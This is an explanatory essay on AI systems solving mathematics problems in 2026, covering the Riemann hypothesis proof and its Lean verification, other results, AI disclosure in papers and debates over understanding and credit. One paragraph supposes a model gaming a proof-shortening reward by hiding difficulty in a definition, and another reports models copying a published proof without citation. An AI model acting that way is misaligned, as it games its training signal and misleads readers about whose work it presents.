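| Solved in special cases | About 100 | 27% of the 372 |
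| With a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
| Papers withdrawn | 3 | 0.4% of the 722 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 | |

If only full solutions count, the success rate was about 6%. That is still much higher than the rates of about 0.6% and 2.5% in Google DeepMind's two earlier trials on Erdős problems. The problems also seem to have been more important on average. Leech and colleagues say the release includes 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest, and at least three results at the level of a Fields Medal.

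But the 6% rate may not apply to other open problems, because the 4,000 were not a random sample. OpenAI had earlier reported a 45% rate, which suggests that the choice of problems can matter a lot.

The October release also weakens one explanation for the models' earlier successes, that they were mainly good at finding counterexamples. Gowers had thought counterexamples were easier for a computer to find than general proofs. About four in five results in the release were general proofs, although some of these covered only special cases.

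The other explanation was that the methods worked mostly in combinatorics and number theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 37 groups of results in combinatorics and 40 in theoretical computer science, each about a tenth of the total. Other groups cover geometry, algebra, logic and probability.

One of the combinatorics results concerns the smallest number of colors needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same color. A triangle with sides of length 1 shows that two are too few, and a pattern of hexagons shows that seven are enough. The model proved that five are too few, so the answer is six or seven.

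In computer science, the model proved that any program that makes random choices and uses very little memory can be replaced by one that computes the same thing without random choices, using only a constant factor more memory.

The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is another general proof. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, and it also has solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. That result would extend to fractions if a certain sort of formula could pick out the whole numbers among them, but nobody had found one. The model's 62-page proof extends the result without such a formula.

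### Errors and costs in the October release

The proof of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new papers in the release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the three withdrawn papers, and the other two used a construction from that paper. All three withdrawals therefore came from one mistake. An undiscovered mistake in a widely used paper could likewise invalidate several others.

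The 17 known problems in the first few days are a minimum, since few people could have read even a fraction of the papers by then. According to the release, some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". The Lean code for some papers never states the main result, and excluding those papers lowers the Lean share slightly, to roughly 250 papers, or 35%.

The results cost little to produce. OpenAI says that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI can't have used 10,000 agents per problem, the number it used for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres cites, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt.

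These figures exclude failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost the same as an average success, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution, excluding the cost of checking the proofs. That is still cheap compared with the salary of a mathematician who might spend years on such a problem.

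OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. The rest of the release gives little information about how the model found its proofs.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result in the October release is about prime numbers. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer.

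The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 here. The connection is the zeta function, which for any s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Apart from the well-understood "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, so on a graph they lie in a vertical strip. Each zero in the strip with real part β adds a wave of height roughly x^β to the error in the prime count, so zeros further to the right mean larger errors. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its center line, where the real part is 1/2.

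Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrow with height. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the center line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

For the primes, this means the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the new bound on the error at that point is about 10^21, or 5% of the count, while the full Riemann hypothesis would give a bound of only about 10^12.

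The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the "vast majority" of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result, even with a possible error of 5%. Many arguments only require the error to be smaller than x by a fixed power of x, and an exponent of 7/8 is enough. The proof also covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

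The paper comes with a Lean proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so its meaning is far easier to check than the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that any such result would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and some of its techniques came from earlier work by Dunn and Radziwiłł. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain divisors.

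This bears on Yang and colleagues' argument that a shortage of data would hold models back in research mathematics. No solved examples of this problem existed for a model to train on, and the nearest published results covered only a small part of the strip. But number theorists had published the separate ideas over many years, so a model could have seen those in training, and the literature mainly lacked the combination of them.

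So the argument was wrong if it meant that a model needs many solved problems similar to the one it is trying to solve. The result doesn't rule out a weaker version, that a model needs a rich literature on the methods. Number theory has such a literature, so the result can't show how well a model would do in a new field with few published techniques. OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the model. It may have overcome the shortage by having earlier models produce huge numbers of attempts at hard problems, as DeepSeek did with contest questions. If so, Yang and colleagues were right about the obstacle but underestimated how easily developers could get around it.

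OpenAI says that this proof, unlike a typical one in the release, didn't come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But experts could read it, and within two weeks number theorists were explaining it to one another.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the original hypothesis every year and nearly all of them fail. Alpöge and Claude's evidence was a formal proof of 17 million lines, which no person had read.

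Torres, again citing Kakaes, describes the proof as the product of months of repeated work in which Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge said he had pointed out the direction and Claude had proposed the key chain of steps. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the October results are, though most of those were much easier.

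People do know roughly how the argument goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. The proof constructs certain weighted sums over the primes and their powers. It shows that, throughout some range from Y to Y^(3/2), these sums stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x. There are such ranges for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero to the right of the center line would push one of these sums over the limit somewhere in a late enough range. So there can be no such zero.
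3. By symmetry, there is no zero to the left of the line either, so all of them lie on it.

In the second stage, for example, a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave roughly x^0.6 high. At x = 10^50, that is 10^30, while a limit of x^0.51 is only about 3 × 10^25. The proof can bring the limit's exponent as close to 1/2 as necessary, so even a zero barely to the right of the line would eventually produce a wave that exceeds the limit. An upper limit is enough because waves rise as well as fall, and the proof uses weights that keep the waves from different sums from simply cancelling.

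Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses deep results from arithmetic geometry and chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, as Torres reports.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms. The draft doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them.

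### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had published four questions for checking AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them to check the proof. They only had to establish that the code compiled, that it proved the right statement, and that no flaw in Lean had let a false step through. They didn't need to understand the argument to do this.

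Compiling turns the code into a complete low-level proof, and fails if any step doesn't follow. Compiling the 175,187 files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first outsider to finish compiling them, on the day of the announcement. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and all got the same low-level proof.

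The next step was to confirm that this was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and not of something else with the same name. Lean lets users define terms however they like, so changing a definition can make a theorem trivial. For example, Lean accepts the following "proof" that every prime is even:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := n = 2

theorem primes_are_even (n : Nat) (h : IsPrime n) : n % 2 = 0 := by
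  unfold IsPrime at h
  subst h
  rfl
```

The trick is in the first line, which defines "prime" to mean "equal to 2". It is easy to spot in a file this short, but a similar change to the definition of the zeta function could be almost impossible to find by reading through 17 million lines.

Fortunately nobody had to read them. Mathlib already contained its own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had checked carefully:

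```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, take any complex number s where the zeta function is zero. If s is not one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then its real part is 1/2. (The formula excludes 1 because the zeta function has no true value there, but Lean has to assign it one.)

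The Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect it. Two programs then confirmed that the statement, including every definition it depends on, is identical to the theorem that the code proves. This rules out the trick with the redefined primes anywhere in the 17 million lines.

Lean itself could still have contained an error, such as the bug Trail of Bits had described in September. To rule this out, people ran the low-level proof through Lean's official checker and several others, written by different people in different programming languages. They used an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious instructions in the original code couldn't interfere. Rubinstein's team reported that the independent checker nanoda had accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. The proof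 uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unfinished steps.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. 虎嗅网 notes that Claude itself completed con-leche, but the verdict doesn't depend on con-leche, because Lean's own checker and several by outside developers reached the same result.

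The Riemann hypothesis would still be unproved only if all of these checkers had the same error and the proof happened to rely on it, or if experts had misread a three-line definition. Either is far less likely than an undetected mistake in an ordinary paper of hundreds of pages.

The same day, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it for months and thought it looked good so far, according to Quanta Magazine. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. The draft may still be repairable, but an expert's months of reading had provided less assurance than a day of machine checking did for a proof that nobody understood.

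Radziwiłł objected that a proof of this kind doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and two years of scrutiny before it pays out a Millennium Prize, but neither is a reason to doubt the result.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of the code was unnecessary. People in the Lean community first tried to shorten it by automatically deleting whatever the final theorems don't use. This removed at most 8%, and the shortened version never compiled, according to Jay. The final argument makes up 6.6% of the original code, and the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked.

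On November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000, with notes and a guide for human readers. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. An ordinary computer with Mathlib installed can compile the compact edition in an hour or two. Rubinstein's team ran it through six checkers, and all of them accepted it.

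Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same ratio of code to text as in the original. The true figure is probably higher, because the team wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible and each line probably contains more. Even so, 1,300 pages would be far shorter than the 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups, so people may well be able to read a full proof eventually.

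The rewrite also shows that the first version's enormous size didn't reflect the difficulty of the mathematics. Agents working in parallel often produce far more code than a proof needs, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Yang–Mills, linear programming and invariant subspaces

Between late October and early December, OpenAI and Anthropic solved three other famous problems and half of a fourth problem. Two of the results are counterexamples, and the other two are general results.

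Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In October, OpenAI released a general, computer-checked proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). This result is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half concerns the smallest possible mass of a particle in the theory and was still open in late November.

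Linear programming means finding the best outcome within a set of linear limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make from its supplies. On November 24, OpenAI released a method whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are, not on how many digits the numbers have, as Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The method works for every linear programming problem.

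The same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shapes that these limits define. On a cube, a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. The conjecture was that suitably short paths always exist, even in very high dimensions. OpenAI's counterexamples, which Lean has checked, also imply that the popular simplex method can't always be fast, because it moves from corner to corner along the edges.

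The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are linear transformations of a space, such as stretches and rotations. In a complex space of finite dimension greater than one, every operator maps at least one smaller, nonzero subspace into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this is also true in Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting. On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample by Claude, and programs had also checked a formal version of it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). The written proof is five pages long.

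## What changed in mathematicians' work, and what models still contribute little to

While OpenAI and Anthropic worked on famous problems, ordinary mathematicians began using similar models for their own papers. Many now say so in print. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints, which are papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them, acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25%, as Abrishami found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026), a count for Epoch AI. By late November it was about half, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

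An acknowledgment of AI can cover anything from correcting the English to finding the main proof. In August, only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, about a quarter of those that acknowledged it.

### What 152 papers disclosed

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes a smaller count that separates these uses. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory from September 14 to 18 and read what each said about AI.

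| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

The true share of papers that used AI for the mathematics was between 35%, if none of the 85 papers without a statement did, and 91%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. Among the papers with a statement, 79% reported using AI for the mathematics, but that figure is a poor guide to the rest because people who used no AI may not think to mention it.

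Some authors also choose not to disclose that they used AI. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because people might judge them for it.

De Bie wrote individually to everyone who had written one of the 152 papers, about 300 people, asking them to add an AI statement or suggesting improvements to the one they had. He got 33 replies, a few of them written by AI. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to say which model they had used. He recommends that statements name the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and whether it was used to explore, prove or review. The publisher Springer has told a journal board he serves on that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year, which should make later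 counts more reliable.

### What mathematicians use models for

In April 2026, Tao told Quanta Magazine that 2025 was the year AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". Some mathematicians found new proof strategies in long conversations with a model, as Ernest Ryu had done with his optimization problem. In other cases, a program formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with little human help. One of De Bie's correspondents said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

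Models also make it practical to try problems in bulk. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University pointed out that if a model tries 1,000 problems and solves 1% of them, that is ten good papers. Ten in one year would make "a fantastic career in mathematics", he said (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026). In OpenAI's October release, the rate of full solutions was about 6%. But somebody has to sort the successes from the failures, and in the trials on Erdős problems this took experts a lot of time.

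Some mathematicians still refuse to use AI. Saul Freedman made clear from the outset that he didn't want it used in any way in his joint work on the "semiregularity problem", a question about highly symmetric networks that dozens of papers had addressed over several decades. His collaborator wrote Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* just after the two announced an answer. People can evidently still solve substantial open problems without AI.

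Others, such as Alpöge and Tsimerman, have gone to work for AI companies. Established mathematicians can choose how to respond, but students have much more to lose. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their use of AI and their job prospects. They did so because most of the public debate had come from Fields medalists, AI companies and established professors.

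Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, also worries about younger mathematicians, though mainly for a different reason. He said at the congress that the evidence so far was that technology had been good for science, but that people were using AI as a pretext for cutting research funding and graduate programs.

### More proofs than people can read

Writing a paper used to take much longer than refereeing it, so journals could usually find enough referees. AI has upset that balance. According to the introduction to *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), papers are becoming easy to produce but still take a lot of work to referee.

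OpenAI released 722 papers on one day in October. If each had two or three referees, as in First Proof, they would need roughly 1,400 to 2,200 reports. Many of the papers also need a specialist in a narrow field, where only a few dozen people may be able to referee them.

Amateurs and less careful users add to the load. Vakil told the audience in July that unsolicited AI-written proofs were probably arriving in his inbox as he spoke, and that he wouldn't check them. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist at the Institute for Advanced Study, expected journals to come under "immense strain".

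William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to urgently require detailed disclosures of AI use. These can help referees decide what to check most carefully, such as a lemma whose proof was written by a model and only skimmed by the author. Kretschmer's essay begins with such a disclosure. He says he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, to remind him of words and to help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself.

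Unlike disclosure, Lean can reduce the amount of checking, at least for correctness. A journal could require a formal proof and ask referees only whether the formal statement is the right one and whether the result is interesting. This requirement would have been unreasonable in 2024, when formalizing a proof could have taken an author months, but models can now do much of that work.

Even so, a reader may learn nothing from a proof that is certainly correct. Tao distinguishes between generating proofs, verifying them, and "digesting" them, or making sense of them in human terms. Models have made generating proofs much easier, and Lean has done the same for verifying them. Digesting them still depends largely on people, though models can help, and mathematicians disagree about how much it matters if digestion falls behind.

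### The dispute over understanding

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that companies were using famous problems as benchmarks when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that many mathematicians shared their alarm.

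The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the proxy used to work well. Kontorovich pointed out that hardly anything depends directly on whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has solutions. But attempts to settle the question led mathematicians to the study of number fields in their own right, and eventually to the links between curves and modular forms that Wiles used. Vakil thought it was far better that the proof had been out of reach for so long, because people had to build those theories to find it.

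On this view, an unreadable machine proof in 1840 would have done damage, because everyone would have known that the theorem was true and fewer people would have had a reason to develop the mathematics around it. A company that solves a problem to advertise its next model has no particular reason to care about this loss.

Radziwiłł made the sharpest version of the complaint when he criticized the Riemann proof. He told Quanta Magazine that a proof in Lean code shows only that symbols follow the rules, whereas the object of mathematics, like that of the rest of science, "is really the question 'why?'" Alpöge had also posted a four-page account of the proof, but Radziwiłł said it contained "nonsensical statements".

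A strong argument on the other side is that it is useful to know a statement is true even if nobody knows why. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, it is enough to try every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. Alpöge and Claude proved the generalized hypothesis along with the original one, so mathematicians have known since November, without having to understand the proof, that this version of the test never gives a wrong answer.

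Knowing the answer also saves people from working in the wrong direction. For decades, people tried to prove the unit distance conjecture, which is false. Once the counterexample appeared, they knew which direction to take, and within weeks some of them used its ideas on the sum-product problem. Kontorovich called this the most interesting thing about the result and hoped it was the start of a "golden age" in which people learn a great deal of mathematics from machines.

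Proofs that are obscure at first can become easier to understand. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that general relativity and quantum mechanics took many brilliant people many years of work, yet universities now routinely teach both to undergraduates. Number theorists were explaining the quasi-Riemann proof to one another within two weeks, and the first simplified version of the Riemann proof came out within five days.

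András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues for this side in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no merit in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He admits he fears for his own job, and thinks that in many recent statements people confuse this fear with the question of what mathematical research is for.

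Juhász may be right about the motives, but the medalists' argument could still be correct. Much of it is about incentives, and there is little evidence about those. The quick work on the quasi-Riemann proof shows that experts will study a famous result closely even after a machine has found it. They may not do the same for the other 370 or so results in the October release, and a student may not spend five years building a theory around a question that a model might answer next month.

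The two sides also disagree less than their heated language suggests. Neither thinks 17 million lines of unexplained code are enough. The practical question is whether companies will pay for explanation as well as discovery. Anthropic's rewrite of the Riemann proof, with notes and a guide for human readers, is encouraging, but it concerned the most famous problem in mathematics, and less famous results may not get the same treatment.

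### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians began to organize over these issues before the autumn results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) started as a community initiative. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* reports that its recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, reviewing papers more strictly and investing in public computing facilities so that universities depend less on large companies.

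The declaration also reserves authorship for people. *Quick clarification on authorship* describes a similar rule at the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. Each author must be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution, and all authors are accountable for the contents. The rule exists so that someone is responsible if a proof turns out to be wrong or to copy someone else's work.

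Some mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system should sometimes get credit. If a model found the whole argument, a paper with only a person's name on it gives a false impression of who did what. The companies have not settled on a convention. OpenAI lists the company as the author of its papers, while Anthropic lists Claude.

The more serious dispute is about credit for earlier human work. After OpenAI released its ten results in August, some experts accused it of research misconduct (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). The First Proof referees had already found models closely adapting a published proof, down to its labels, without citing it. Sloman, in Scientific American, quotes one supporter of the declaration who objects that companies use mathematicians' work to develop AI without their consent. Better citation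 would address the uncredited borrowing but not the lack of consent.

### Questions and definitions

All the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked, usually decades earlier. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that answering existing questions leaves out the most important parts of mathematics.

Ord describes mathematics as a series of activities that machines have taken over one at a time. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation, until calculators and computers took it over. Over the last 40 years, programs such as Mathematica have automated most of the routine manipulation of formulas. In his account, proof is next, and asking the right questions and opening new fields rank above it. Even the ability to prove anything would not by itself enable a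 machine to do either.

His argument about questions starts from how many there are. If a line in a journal holds 80 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there are 50^80, or about 10^136, ways to fill it, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to list. A machine that settled one every microsecond for 100 trillion years would get through roughly 3 × 10^27, only enough to cover the strings of up to 16 symbols. A machine that only judged how interesting each question was would also run out of time, so a mathematician must have some way of going almost directly to the good ones.

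There are too many possible questions to list them all, but this doesn't show that finding good ones is especially hard for a language model. There are at least as many possible proofs, and models now find proofs without going through them all, because training taught them which steps are promising. The number of possible questions therefore matters only if there is some reason why training can't also teach models which questions are promising.

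Ord also uses information theory to argue that asking a question can be half the work or more. If a theorem takes 200 bits (yes-or-no choices) to write down, the answer to "Is this true?" supplies only one of them, so the question already contained the other 199. But a question about a dull or arbitrary statement of the same length also contains 199 bits. The calculation measures how much a question specifies, but gives little indication of how hard the question was to find or whether it was worth asking.

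Ord's historical argument is more persuasive. Before probability theory introduced the concepts of expectation, independence and variance, mathematicians could not state most questions about chance precisely. Nothing had prevented people from inventing the theory in antiquity. He thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures drawn in the sand, yet it took another two thousand years for anyone to have them. They came late because nobody had thought to ask about them, not because they needed a long chain of difficult proofs.

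Number theory has a good example on a smaller scale. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. In the system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, this fails:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

None of these four factors breaks down any further. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind found a remedy, which was to allow "ideal" factors that don't correspond to any number in the system. With three of them, P, Q and R, the numbers factor as follows:

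- 2 = P × P
- 3 = Q × R
- 1 + √−5 = P × Q
- 1 − √−5 = P × R

Both factorizations of 6 now come to P × P × Q × R, so they are the same. Dedekind's version of this idea, the "ideal", became one of the basic concepts of algebra. OpenAI's model relied on it in the unit distance proof, where one obstacle was that some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number. The model used the concept with great skill, but people had invented it about 150 years earlier.

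Several mathematicians at the July congress also thought the emphasis on proof was misplaced. Kontorovich called solving problems "just one small component" of the work, alongside finding definitions, structures and new questions. Venkatesh compared research to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. A mathematician explores a subject, looks for an account of it that colleagues will find interesting, and usually knows what is right long before filling in the details.

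### Why training may not teach models to build theories

Ord suggests that models might be worse at this than at proof because nobody has a good test for it, and so nobody has good training data or an automatic reward for it.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts. Lean can score a proof in seconds or hours, but a definition isn't true or false, so Lean can't score its value. For example, one could call a whole number "lucky-cubed" if its digits add up to a prime and its cube contains a 7. Lean would accept this worthless definition as readily as Dedekind's definition of an ideal, which reorganized a large part of mathematics.

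The difference shows only in what people later do with a definition. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has pointed out that a new concept may take a century to prove useful. Bernhard Riemann described his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein's general theory of relativity, which depends on it, followed in 1915. Training can take millions of attempts, so a reward that arrived 61 years after each one would be no use.

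As a quicker substitute, developers could, for example, reward definitions that make known proofs shorter, since a good concept often does that. But a model could cheat by hiding the difficulty inside the definition, as in the Lean example that defined "prime" to mean "equal to 2". Developers would have to reward definitions that shorten many proofs, including ones the model hadn't seen when it wrote the definition. That would be harder to exploit, but it would favor concepts that tidy up existing mathematics over those that open a new field, where there are no proofs yet to shorten.

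Another substitute would be a grader model trained on mathematicians' opinions of what is interesting. DeepSeek did something similar for proofs, starting from scores by human experts. Further checks could confirm or reject the faults that grader flagged, because a fault in a proof is either there or not. Judgments of what is interesting can't be checked in this way. A grader trained on them would also learn to favor whatever mathematicians already like, while some of the most valuable concepts looked strange or pointless at first.

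These difficulties make it plausible that models will be slower to build theories than they were to find proofs. But Ord himself allows that models might have picked up the skill from pretraining, or as a by-product of learning to prove things, and that AI could start doing this work very soon.

### A Millennium problem solved without new theory

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if Ord is right that models can't ask powerful questions or find new fields, then they solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities.

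The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined well-known ideas, although many mathematicians had expected this and other great problems to require new theory. Existing theory evidently contained far more undiscovered results than people had supposed, and persistence and a wide knowledge of the literature were enough to find them.

But it doesn't refute Ord, who had said that deep work would remain even if AI automated proof completely. Patel agrees with him about mathematics. He writes that inventing topology or group theory matters far more than knowing how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart, and that people care about such questions mainly because they may lead to new theories. His point is about AI research, where a method that works is valuable whether or not anyone understands it.

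Existing theory may not keep yielding results at the rate of 2026. Ord thinks that work within a field soon runs into diminishing returns, as people prove the theorems that are both deep and within reach, and that new fields supply more of them. If he is right, models that only solve problems will eventually run out of the good questions people have left them. That could take a long time, because thousands of problems are still open.

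Daniel Litt has stressed how uneven the models' abilities are. In May he still saw little effect from AI in his own field, algebraic geometry. The models' abilities have since become somewhat less uneven. The Riemann proof uses deep results from arithmetic geometry, a neighboring field, so models can work with existing advanced theory. They have shown much less ability to decide what theory a field should develop next. The models tested on Soohak, which date from around the end of 2025, often failed even to notice when a question made no sense.

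There is some evidence from 2026 of models doing small parts of this work. The programs that Quanta Magazine described in April formulated their own conjectures. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had to invent thousands of intermediate statements, and the quasi-Riemann paper includes a new sieve that may be useful elsewhere. In the last two cases, though, the model was working toward a theorem that people had chosen, which gave a quick test of whether a new statement or tool was any good. No model has yet produced a concept that mathematicians widely study for its own sake.

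That absence is weaker evidence than it looks. AI companies have mostly used their models on famous problems, which Kontorovich attributes to marketing, and have published little about attempts to build theories. And if Sanderson is right about how long it takes for a concept's value to become clear, an important definition that a model wrote this year could easily be unnoticed in one of the 722 papers.

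## Forecasts of AI in mathematics and how they turned out

Most forecasts of AI in mathematics since 2021 have been too low. One large survey's forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, but in 2026 models far exceeded nearly everyone's expectations.

### Test scores

In August 2021, when the best score on the MATH test was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the test, started a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Professional forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. But on June 30, 2022, Google published a score of 50.3% for its model Minerva, about what the forecasters had expected three years later.

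The contest's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made some of the forecasts look worse than they were. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't apply to a separate forecast that Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 to make. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

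The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and most of the others were specialists in the subjects covered. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Superforecasters assigned a probability of 9.3% to the score that models had achieved on the MATH benchmark by June 2025, and specialists assigned 21.4%.

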